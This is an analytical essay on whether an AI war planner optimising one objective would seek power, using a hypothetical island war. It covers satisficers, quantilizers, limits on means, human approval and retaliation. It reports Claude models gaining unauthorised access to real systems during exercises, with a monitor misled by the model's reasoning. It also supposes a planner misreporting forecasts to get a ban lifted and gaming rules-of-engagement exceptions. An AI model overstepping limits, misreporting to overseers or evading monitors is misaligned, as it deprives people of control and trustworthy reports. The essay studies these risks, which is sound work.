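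Blue could ask for less certainty instead of adding penalties. Satisficing, an idea usually credited to the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) define a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability among the options whose expected score reaches a threshold.

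With a threshold of 0.85, plans B, C and D all qualify, and the rule doesn't choose among them. If the planner picks one at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the plan involves bombing Red's capital. The average death toll is about 112,000, eleven times that of plan B.

The threshold also excludes plan A, the least violent of the four. A commander who asks for 95% confidence probably means to be prudent, but only plan D meets that threshold. At 98%, no plan qualifies, and the designers have to decide whether the planner should report this or search for another plan.

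*Mild optimization*, a wiki page about AI systems that do a job without overdoing it, distinguishes two rules that people often confuse. Under the weaker rule, an AI told to paint a car pink gets no credit for painting a second car, but it still has reason to keep raising the chance that it has painted the first. The stronger rule sets a threshold for the chance of success, which allows the AI to stop after one coat of paint. It still permits an extreme plan, because an extreme plan also meets the threshold.

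For the same reason, a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the task. Ordinary software could produce the same result by accident. Suppose the planner queries a simulation tool for a plan that scores at least 0.85. If the tool's developers made it return the highest-scoring plan, the planner receives D and accepts it.

A natural repair is to choose the acceptable plan with the fewest expected deaths, which is B. This requires no exchange rate between lives and the island, and it resembles what a decent staff officer would probably do. But the planner is then optimizing again, this time for low casualties. *Mild optimization* warns that a system trying as hard as it can to minimize its side effects would exploit even a subtle flaw in how designers measure them. The planner might, for example, deport the island's whole civilian population in the first week so that none of them could die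 there.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers also show the general tendency that the power-seeking theorems describe. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser survives under four of the six possible orders and dies under two. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under two of the orders and has an even chance under the other four, so no order makes it more likely to die than to survive.

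The result also holds for an agent that tries to get the *worst* outcome, which suggests that it depends more on the number of outcomes than on ambition. Like the earlier theorems, it counts relabelled goals, so Blue can't use it to predict what a satisficer with the island order would do. Blue can predict that from the list of plans and the threshold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way to limit how hard a planner optimises, called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a frequency, such as how often people would choose it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best tenth (or some other fraction) of the distribution, and picks an action from that part at random in proportion to the original frequencies.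 MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, compares the result to a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

Suppose that Blue's staff, left to themselves, would propose plan A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 9% and D 1%, and that D scores highest, followed by C, B and A. The best tenth of their proposals then consists of D's 1% and C's 9%, so a quantilizer choosing from that tenth picks C 90% of the time and D 10%. The best half also includes all of B's 30% and 10 percentage points of A's 60%. A quantilizer choosing from that half picks A 20% of the time, B 60%, C 18% and D 2%.

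| | Staff alone | Best half | Best tenth | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan B | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan C | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Plan D | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of holding the island | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Expected deaths | 9,450 | 16,900 | 52,500 | 300,000 |
| Guaranteed ceiling on expected deaths | | 18,900 | 94,500 | none |

The last row comes from Taylor's main result. If the quantilizer keeps a fraction *q* of the base distribution, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

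expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The best tenth can do at most ten times as much expected harm as the staff's own choices, and the best hundredth at most a hundred times as much. The bound covers harms that nobody has measured or even thought of. Blue doesn't have to put a value on the neutral country's sovereignty to know that the best half will at most double the expected damage to it. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

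A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli show that when this distribution is uniform, quantilizers have the same tendency as maximisers towards larger sets of outcomes. If Blue's staff proposed all four plans equally often, the best tenth would contain only D.

MIRI expects a quantilizer to be less likely to seize resources if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution, as it probably would be for an AI asked to cure cancer. In war, however, two of the subgoals are routine. Staff officers often propose destroying missile bases and sometimes propose taking ports, so a quantilizer that imitates them will too. In the example, only 10% of the officers' plans involve invading the neutral country, counting plan D, which includes the port, but every plan in the best tenth does.

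A staff may also propose plans it would not carry out. Planners sometimes include an extreme option to make the others look moderate. If that is where D's 1% comes from, its true frequency may be close to zero, and the quantilizer is treating a rhetorical device as a sincere recommendation. In their model of catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use a baseline much less informed than a military staff, which knows where Red's capital is. Their baseline, such as a neural network with random settings, can do little harm because it has no information about its surroundings.

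MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a 90-day war is a long series of decisions. Suppose Blue draws up a new plan every week, thirteen times, and each plan the staff writes has a 1% chance of including a strike on the capital. The staff alone would strike the capital at least once in about 12% of wars. A planner that picked from the best tenth of plans every week would do so in about 75%. Choosing one plan for the whole war avoids this, but then the planner can't respond to anything Red does.

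A quantilizer also will not recommend a good plan that the staff would never propose. Plan N, the treaty on fishing and shipping, had a 0.98 chance of keeping the island, but if nobody on a military staff would propose it, its frequency is zero. The rule screens out unusual diplomatic plans along with monstrous ones.

### Quantilizers and language models

*MONA* (2025) lists quantilization among the known ways to avoid over-optimisation, along with stopping training early and penalising the model for straying from the original. All three methods rely on the starting point being safer than the optimum.

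*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why that may be true. A system can produce three outputs, with frequencies of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. An optimizer therefore always picks the third, which is the rarest and the worst. Its average quality is 0.40, compared with 0.74 for sampling at the original frequencies. The example does not include a quantilizer, but one that sampled from the top-scoring tenth of the original distribution would average 0.80, and one that sampled from the top-scoring half would average 0.88. In this case, a little optimization is better than either none or a lot.

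Some AI planners may already be rough quantilizers unintentionally. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses best-of-*N*, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A planner that drafts ten courses of action and ranks them in a simulation does much the same. Best-of-*N* makes any plan at most *N* times as likely as it was in a single draft, which gives the same bound on expected harm as keeping the best *N*th of plans.

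If the drafts follow the staff's frequencies, a set of ten will include plan D about 10% of the time, a set of a hundred 63% of the time, and a set of a thousand almost always. D wins whenever it is among the drafts. Scale AI advertises its planning software partly on the ability to test more courses of action, and more drafts move a planner from quantilizing towards optimizing. That is harmless if the score captures everything Blue cares about. If it doesn't, some of the extra speed goes into finding harmful plans that a slower staff would have missed by luck.

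*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also reports that the gap between optimising what people want and optimising a flawed score grows exponentially with the size of the score's errors, and with the inverse of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Halving a small penalty can therefore do far more harm than halving a large one.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* is sceptical that quantilizing adds much to a language model. Stricter selection weakens the guarantee and adds little capability. Keeping the best tenth of plans multiplies the bound on harm by ten, but amounts to only about 3.3 bits of selection (log₂ 10). Training a larger model for longer would probably add more. A generative model may also have learned to imitate very capable or deceptive agents as well as staff officers, and picking its highest-scoring plans makes it more likely that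 those plans come from imitating such agents.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a flawed objective turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people treat it as a target.) If that is right, Blue can't know whether a tenth is a safe fraction. The quantilizer's bound holds for every fraction, so Blue can still know the most by which the quantilizer could multiply the expected hidden harm of its staff's plans, though not how large that harm is.

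Maier and colleagues start from the argument that training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, because data, model size and computing time are all finite. This also bears on the optimizer premise, since a planner trained to maximise the chance of holding the island would then be at most an approximate optimizer. Its errors would not necessarily make it more cautious.

### When nobody has settled the aim

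All these methods assume there is an objective to limit. Wars often have several disputed aims, and governments change them as the war goes on, so one could object that there is no fixed objective for a machine to optimise. Jon Lindsay raised an objection of this kind in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2023.

Even if the aim is worded precisely, the preferences behind it may be inconsistent. Suppose three ministers decide Blue's policy by majority vote. The first wants as little fighting as possible and ranks A above B above C. The second thinks passive defence will fail and ranks B above C above A. The third thinks Blue should either secure the port before provoking Red or not provoke Red at all, and so ranks C above A above B. Two ministers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each minister is consistent, but the cabinet's preferences are circular, like those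 of Omohundro's traveller, so no score could represent them.

This shows that a government may not have a single objective, but its software still needs one to rank plans in a simulation. Somebody has to write code that turns each result into a number, and the code will produce a ranking whether or not the ministers ever agreed on an objective. If they can't agree, the number will reflect whatever the programmers or the staff found easiest to measure, such as who holds the island on day 90. The objection therefore partly strengthens the case for concern, because the less a government has settled its aims, the surer it can be that the score leaves some of them out.

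Software does not always need its goal expressed as a single number, though. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning method that keeps several measures separate. The user describes a set of acceptable results, for example ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent plans its actions so that the expected totals fall inside that set. Because it doesn't maximise anything, designers have room to steer it towards cautious actions.

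For the island, Blue's ministers might accept any plan with at least a 0.85 chance of success and at most 20,000 expected deaths. Of plans A to D, only B qualifies. Ministers might agree on those two figures even if they could never agree on the value of a life.

The method has a gap because it constrains outcomes only in expectation. Suppose the planner chose B with a probability of 97% and D with 3%. The chance of holding the island would be about 0.90 and the expected death toll would be 18,700, so the method would accept this lottery even though one of its two outcomes is the bombing of Red's capital. The extra safety rules that Dima and colleagues discuss would have to exclude it. Their algorithm also assumes that the agent always knows the true state of its world, which no commander does.

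A language model can also take the dispute itself as input. Its instructions might state that the president wants the island, that the finance minister wants the shipping lanes open by autumn, and that an ally has asked Blue not to strike the mainland. If the model weighs all of this when it ranks plans, the single-objective premise is false for that planner. If it instead returns whichever draft scores highest in a simulation that measures only the chance of holding the island, the other aims affect which plans it drafts but not which one it returns.

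Revision helps only when it comes in time. The planner ranks plans by the current version of its order until a new version replaces it. If the cabinet reviews its aims every two weeks, it can drop plan C while the troops are still loading, but it can't take back a strike on the capital that Blue carried out three days after the last meeting.

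## Whether limits on means and authority stop the argument

A government can leave the order unchanged but restrict what its forces may do to fulfil it. It can also withhold authority to act until a person approves. Either step could make the freedom-of-action premise false, and armed forces routinely take both.

### Constraints, restraints and rules of engagement

American staffs plan from JP 5-0, the keystone document for joint planning according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page. In JP 5-0, a constraint is something a higher command requires the force to do, and a restraint is something it forbids. The manual's example of a constraint is the requirement that Eisenhower liberate Paris in 1944 instead of bypassing it. Its example of a restraint is the ban on MacArthur striking Chinese targets north of the Yalu River during the Korean War. The manual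 is only official advice, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the commander's judgment above it, but MacArthur had to respect the Yalu limit because it was an order.

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and how forces may fight. Commanders often ask for changes to them during a war. American rules preserve the right of self-defence against a hostile act, or a clear intention to commit one, from any source.

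The law of armed conflict applies whatever the orders are. The principle of distinction flatly forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a planner could not apply it without estimating both the harm and the advantage.

The law would rule out less of Blue's list than one might hope. Red's missile bases are military targets, so plan B is probably lawful if Blue takes care to limit harm to nearby civilians. Plan C is unlawful because neutral territory is inviolable, with narrow exceptions when the neutral state can't or won't stop the enemy from using it. Plan D includes plan C, so it is unlawful too. But without the port, plan D is an attack on military headquarters and arms factories, and a government lawyer might well approve much of it.

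### Forbidding strikes on Red's mainland

Suppose Blue's government forbids strikes on the enemy's mainland, as Truman's did. This rules out plan B, which consists of such strikes, and plans C and D, which include everything in B. Only plan A seems to remain, with a 0.80 chance of holding the island.

A capable planner will look for a better plan that the rule permits. Say it finds a plan to blockade Red's coast and seize the neutral port as a base for the blockading ships, with a 0.88 chance of success. Call this plan E, in place of the earlier idea of occupying Red's coast, which would hardly be possible without strikes on the mainland. The new plan obeys the rule completely but still serves all three subgoals. The blockade wears down Red's forces by cutting off their fuel and spare parts, seizing the port gains territory, and the ships that Blue stops can no longer supply an invasion.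 The neutral country is no better off than under plan C.

Blue could also forbid entry into neutral territory, as the law already requires. A blockade without the port might have a 0.85 chance of success, and the planner would then recommend it. Each new rule prevents some harm, but the planner will still pursue the three subgoals wherever the rules allow.

Lifting the ban would raise the planner's best score from 0.88 to 0.97. Economists call this gain of 0.09 the ban's shadow price. Before the planner thought of plan E, the gain would have been 0.17, the gap between D and A. Having E as a good permitted alternative therefore roughly halves the planner's incentive to get round the ban or have someone lift it. If Blue also bans the port, lifting both bans would raise the score by 0.12. Adding prohibitions can never reduce the planner's gain from lifting them all, which is a reason to give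 it some acceptable way of doing its job.

MacArthur's case shows the same pressure in a human commander. He wanted to bomb the bridges over the Yalu, and Washington eventually let him attack the Korean ends. He went on arguing in public for a wider war, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. The 0.09 difference would be enough for an AI planner to favour lifting the restriction, even without MacArthur's pride or politics.

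### The difference between a prohibition and a cost

Engineers could enforce the government's rule by deleting every plan that includes a strike on the mainland, or by deducting points from the plan's score. A deduction works like the weight on deaths, in that the planner will still choose a strike if it adds more to the score than the deduction takes away.

| | No rule | Deduct 0.05 | Deduct 0.10 | Prohibit |
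|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plan B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | removed |
| Plan C | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | removed |
| Plan D | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | removed |
| Plan E | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Choice | D | D | E | E |
| Choice if the blockade becomes impossible | D | D | D | A |

A deduction of 0.05 doesn't change the planner's choice. A deduction of 0.10 exceeds the shadow price of 0.09, so it produces the same choice as a prohibition as long as the blockade is possible. In the last row, Red's allies start escorting its freighters and the blockade becomes impossible. The planner with the deduction then bombs the capital, while the planner with the prohibition falls back on defending the island. A deduction is most likely to fail when the war is going badly, which is when the government most needs the rule. A staff that tested the planner in peacetime might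 miss this and conclude that the deduction and the prohibition were equivalent.

Prohibitions also have problems, because any plan carries some risk of breaking the rule by accident. An interceptor fired from the island, for example, might come down on Red's coast. If the engineers remove every plan with any such risk, they remove plan A too. If they allow a 1% chance, an optimizer will tend to favour plans that use up nearly all of it, because risk below the limit doesn't lower a plan's score. The engineers must also define a strike. A cyberattack that shuts down a power station on the mainland might fall outside the definition, and so might an attack there by an ally using weapons from Blue.

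Exceptions to the limits are harder still. Suppose Blue's rules of engagement allow it to destroy any launcher on the mainland that has fired at Blue's ships. The planner then has a reason to put an old frigate within range of Red's missile bases and wait. If Red fires, Blue may destroy the launchers, which achieves part of plan B. Losing the frigate and its crew doesn't lower the planner's score. A human officer could think of the same trick, and some have probably been tempted to use it, but they would usually have to persuade several other people to sail on the frigate.

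Limits on means change what an optimizer recommends, sometimes a great deal. In the example, they eliminate Blue's capital strikes and, with them, most of the expected deaths. But the planner still favors plans with a higher chance of success.

### Human approval under American policy

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy on machines and the use of force. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of a Department of Defense summary. People who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

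An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, so it is looser than it may sound. The article also objects to the phrase "in the loop" because it suggests continuous human supervision. It says the important human judgment comes earlier, when someone authorises force before a weapon is used. On that view, a commander could approve a plan on day 1 and leave autonomous drones to carry out parts of it for some time afterwards.

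The directive also concerns weapons, and the island planner isn't one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A system that only writes and ranks plans seems to fall outside them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including software that selects targets and decides when to strike. That definition would cover a planner that chose targets, but perhaps not one that only compared broad strategies.

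In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This bears on the freedom-of-action premise because vendors can restrict their models more tightly than the law does, and the policy would remove those extra restrictions. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do about the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The update was due in early September, so the directive's 2023 wording may not last.

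Congress was partly moving the other way. Liang notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require that operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that there are records of how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The targeting records would be especially useful with an optimizer, because they could show whether it had chosen the port for a reason the government would accept. The bill's passage was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

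### When the planner only advises

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes between chatbots that advise a decision-maker, systems that suggest courses of action but can't execute them, and agents with authority to act. Only the agents have freedom of action by themselves. The other two need people to carry out their plans, so for them the premise depends on what those people will agree to.

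A high approval rate doesn't show how much freedom such a planner has. A commander who accepts nineteen of its twenty recommendations may be approving them with little scrutiny, or may be rejecting the one that calls for bombing a capital.

People can catch problems that are visible in a plan. Someone without technical training can see that plan D attacks Red's capital, and a legal adviser should spot the neutral port in plan E. A missing plan is harder to notice. If the planner never generates plan N, the treaty on fishing and shipping, the commander sees only more and less violent ways of fighting and may not think to ask for another option. The chances of success are also hard to check. A staff officer can question the assumptions behind an estimate of 0.97, but can't fight the war repeatedly to find out whether it should have been 0.91.

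Another difficulty is that small steps can add up to a plan the commander would reject, such as plan C, the seizure of the port. A planner that revises its advice every week might first recommend leasing a pier, then posting guards on it, then taking over the harbour radar because Red's agents have been using it. Each step could be a reasonable answer to that week's problem, and the planner need not have intended the sequence from the start. After two months Blue could control the port though nobody had approved plan C.

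Paul Scharre argues more broadly in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that as machines take over more of the work, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people will be unable to supervise all of it effectively and will have to trust the system. An AI might also selectively give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about the enemy. He recalls the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Humans were in the loop both times, but automation had helped keep them from understanding how the system worked. Patriot was much simpler than a language model, and its operators had a narrower task than judging a campaign plan. A staff choosing a plan usually has more time than they did, however.

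As with the commander who approved plan D only half the time, a planner has a reason to shape its advice if its designers score what happens after the advice, and not how well each plan would do if Blue carried it out. Such a planner may also gain by getting a rule changed. Under the ban on mainland strikes, it could recommend plan E at once, or it could urge the government to lift the ban so that Blue can carry out plan D. Say that waiting for an answer lowers E's chance from 0.88 to 0.86 if the government refuses, but doesn't affect D. Urging is then better whenever

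0.97*p* + 0.86(1 − *p*) > 0.88,

where *p* is the chance that the government agrees. This holds once *p* is above about 18%. There's nothing sinister about asking, and a staff that thought a rule was costing lives would be right to tell its government so.

But the planner also supplies the figures. Suppose the government would lift the ban for a gain of at least 0.15. The true gain is 0.09, so it should refuse. If the planner reports E's chance as 0.80 instead of 0.88, the gain looks like 0.17 and the government agrees. Nobody would discover the error, because Blue would never have tried plan E. Rewarding a planner for accurate forecasts doesn't fully solve this, since Blue can check only the forecast for the plan it adopts. It would probably help more to get the estimates from a separate system that gains nothing from the choice of plan.

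Designers might also score a planner by how highly staff officers rate its recommendations, which would reward it for recommending what officers like. This planner could be safer than one that optimizes for the island if the officers are cautious, but if they admire boldness, it could recommend plan D again, with an explanation that appeals more to them.

Limiting the planner to giving advice weakens the freedom-of-action premise but does not always defeat it. The limit helps most when the planner's score does not depend on its influence on the commander, and when the commander has time, has other sources of information and is truly willing to refuse.

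### Whether models keep to limits

The argument so far has assumed that a planner obeys the prohibitions it has. That is a fair assumption for software that deletes forbidden plans from a list, but it needs evidence when the planner is a language model that reads its limits as text or is supposed to know the law from its training.

Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models, all old by the standards of late 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six fictional nations, all run by the same model. On every turn, each nation picked up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, and five were on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as ports and power stations. The other five were on plainly civilian targets,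 including a hospital and a refugee camp. The models could therefore break the principle of distinction, and the study counted how often they did.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

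Six nations with three actions a turn can take at most 252 actions in a simulation, and even Llama's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of that maximum. A low rate still matters when the action is bombing a hospital, and a short trial could easily miss strikes this rare. The average expected civilian deaths from the models' civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall derived the death tolls from a few historical cases and treats them as a way to compare models, not as forecasts.

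The results are better evidence that these models did not treat the law as a firm limit than that they were pursuing the three subgoals. Bombing a refugee camp does little to win an air war, so an optimizer would have been unlikely to do it. The dual-use strikes fit the argument more closely. They outnumbered civilian strikes by about five to one for Llama and sixteen to one for Gemini, as one might expect from a system that avoids the clearest prohibitions but still tries to weaken its opponent. A menu on which half the actions were strikes might also produce this pattern, as Drinkall acknowledges. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better with the same menu.

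More recent models have exceeded the limits of their tasks outside war games. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that the exercises were simulations, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet.

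In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By its September assessment, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which it calls recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide anything. These are the developer's own conclusions, though Anthropic has also given the independent evaluator METR access to the transcripts for a separate investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately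 given a model internet access.

That interpretation is close to the single-objective premise. The models had a task, and access to other people's systems seemed to help with it. Nobody had to give them a separate goal of gaining power or harming the companies they attacked. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This is less reassuring about a war planner, because its users routinely ask it to plan attacks.

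The models had not exactly disobeyed an order, however. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but they did not forbid the models to get it or specify which systems were in scope. Blue would make the same mistake if it told its planner that Red's capital was out of range and assumed that this prohibited an attack. The statement would no longer restrain the planner once Blue acquired longer-range missiles.

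Clearer limits helped in some cases. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried the company most, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its exercise, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way in a real environment.

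Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A commander deciding whether to approve a plan could make the same mistake by relying mainly on the planner's own explanation, even if the planner did not intend to deceive anyone.

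## Whether the reactions of others cancel the gain

The figures in the island table take the net-gain premise for granted. To test it, suppose that plan D's 0.97 holds only if no other country joins the war. With probability *q*, the strike on Red's capital brings in Red's allies or alarmed neighbours, and Blue's chance of holding the island falls to 0.30. Plan D then scores

0.97 × (1 − *q*) + 0.30 × *q* = 0.97 − 0.67*q*.

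The plan to bomb the capital ranks below plan C once the probability of a wider war, *q*, exceeds about 0.045, below B once it exceeds about 0.10, and below A once it exceeds about 0.25. A one-in-twenty risk of a wider war is therefore enough to stop an optimizer from choosing to bomb the capital.

The threshold is so low because the step from C to D gains at most 0.03 and puts 0.67 at risk. Destroying the missile bases gains 0.10. If that could also bring in other countries and cut the chance to 0.30, it would still be worth doing as long as the risk of that reaction was below about 17%. Reactions therefore weigh most against the extreme steps, where there is little left to gain. So the net-gain premise is more likely to hold for a planner that goes a little beyond defence than for one that never stops.

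Invading a neutral country might also widen the war. If plan C carries a 10% risk of the same intervention, it scores 0.876, worse than B. But D also includes the invasion, and if bombing the capital adds no further risk, D scores 0.903, just ahead of B. If outside powers treat seizing a port and attacking a capital as equally intolerable, they give Blue no reason to stop at the port. To deter the attack on the capital, they have to hold part of their response in reserve.

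A more ambitious plan can also prevent Blue from reaching a settlement. Suppose the original figures assume a war that lasts until day 90, and an earlier ceasefire would raise the chance of holding the island to 0.99. If plan D kills everyone who could agree to a ceasefire, the chance under D stays at 0.97. Plan C would overtake D only if the chance of a ceasefire under C were above 60%, and plan A would need about 90%. So the loss of a settlement restrains this planner less than one might expect, because its objective counts only the few points a ceasefire adds to the chance of holding the island, not the people who would survive.

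### How well anyone can estimate the risk

If plan C provokes nobody, a planner that puts *q* at 0.03 recommends D, and one that puts it at 0.06 recommends C. Blue's staff would have trouble telling which estimate is closer to the truth. Even with forty comparable past attacks, two of which had brought in other countries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

Underestimating *q* does more harm than overestimating it. If the planner estimates *q* at 0.03 when it is 0.20, it picks D, whose true score is 0.836, about 0.10 less than C's. If it estimates 0.20 when *q* is 0.03, it picks C, which scores only 0.01 less than D. A well-designed optimizer would allow for this by averaging over its uncertainty. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to *q* being 0.01 and 10% to its being 0.50. The average is 0.059, so it chooses C, whereas a planner that used only the most likely value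 would choose D.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that AI can provide good estimates of this kind. Under two principles from the just war tradition, governments should not start wars they will probably lose or launch limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Applying these principles requires forecasts, but past cases may be poor guides because success means something different in each war. Armies also win or lose partly through will and luck, which nobody can measure. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as body counts and underestimated their enemy's staying power.

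Renic accepts that people also have a bad record of predicting wars. Governments have regularly overestimated their chances of victory, and in 2022 Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Renic's remedy is a "tragic sensibility", which means accepting that foresight has limits. For Blue, that might mean refusing plan D even when the estimate of *q* is 0.03, because nobody should trust the estimate that far. Averaging gives an optimizer some of this caution, but only if its uncertainty is well calibrated.

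### Retaliation that never reaches the island

In the example, Blue loses the island because of the wider war. Other reactions could do Blue terrible harm but leave the island safe. Suppose Red answers plan D with missiles that kill 200,000 people in Blue's cities, while the chance of holding the island drops only from 0.97 to 0.96. D still has the highest score. Or suppose one of Red's allies needs four months to mobilise. It would arrive after the day-90 deadline, so it wouldn't affect the score. Adding a weight on deaths, as an earlier section did, would account for the attack on the cities, but to account for the ally, the score would also have to cover what happens after the deadline.

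Retaliation can even help the planner. In September 1940, after British raids on Berlin, the German air force turned from bombing British airfields to bombing London. Many historians think the change gave the Royal Air Force's fighter squadrons a much-needed rest. A planner ordered only to keep the airfields open would have had a reason to provoke the bombing of London.

The net-gain premise can therefore hold for the planner but not for Blue. The risk of retaliation deters the planner only from plans whose consequences would reach the island in time.

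### An older argument about states

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states seek power without limit. Their arguments resemble those about AI planners, with survival as the goal and power as the convergent subgoal.

John Mearsheimer set out the case for unlimited power-seeking, known as offensive realism, in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder 2002) lists its five assumptions: no authority stands above states, great powers have some ability to attack each other, no state can be sure of another's intentions, survival is every state's primary goal, and states act rationally. Mearsheimer infers that a great power will try to increase its share of power until it dominates its region.

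States fear each other largely because they are uncertain about each other's intentions. In an interview published as *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer argues that states which wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have nothing to fear. But nobody can know what another state will want in ten years, and there is no one to call for help, so he concludes that the safest course is to be very strong.

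Kenneth Waltz, the leading defensive realist, would accept most of these assumptions but not the conclusion. He thought states try to keep their position and seek only an "appropriate" amount of power, partly because others will combine against a state that becomes too strong. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, calls defensive realists satisficers and offensive realists maximizers. A planner with a threshold differs from an optimizer in the same way.

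*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when restraint is reasonable. The security dilemma is that measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. It is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Charles Glaser builds on this to argue that cooperation can be a form of self-help, since a state that limits its offensive weapons gives its rivals less reason to arm. Mearsheimer answers that offence and defence are hard to tell apart in practice. In the island example, sea mines off Blue's own beaches are fairly clearly defensive, but long-range missiles are much harder to classify because Blue could use them to destroy either Red's bases or its capital.

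Snyder is puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer reach such different conclusions from similar assumptions. He suggests that Mearsheimer also assumes, without saying so, that great powers value security very highly. If security is the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some period, a state should seek more of it only while the increase is worth more than what the state gives up to get it. Waltz expects a state to reach that limit well before it dominates its region.

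For an AI planner, the missing assumption is the single-objective premise. The gains in the island table shrink from 0.10 to 0.04 to 0.03, much as Waltz would expect, but the planner keeps pursuing them because its score gives no value to anything it gives up. Blue's engineers decide how much security their planner will seek when they write its score, perhaps without noticing, whereas scholars have to infer from history how much states want.

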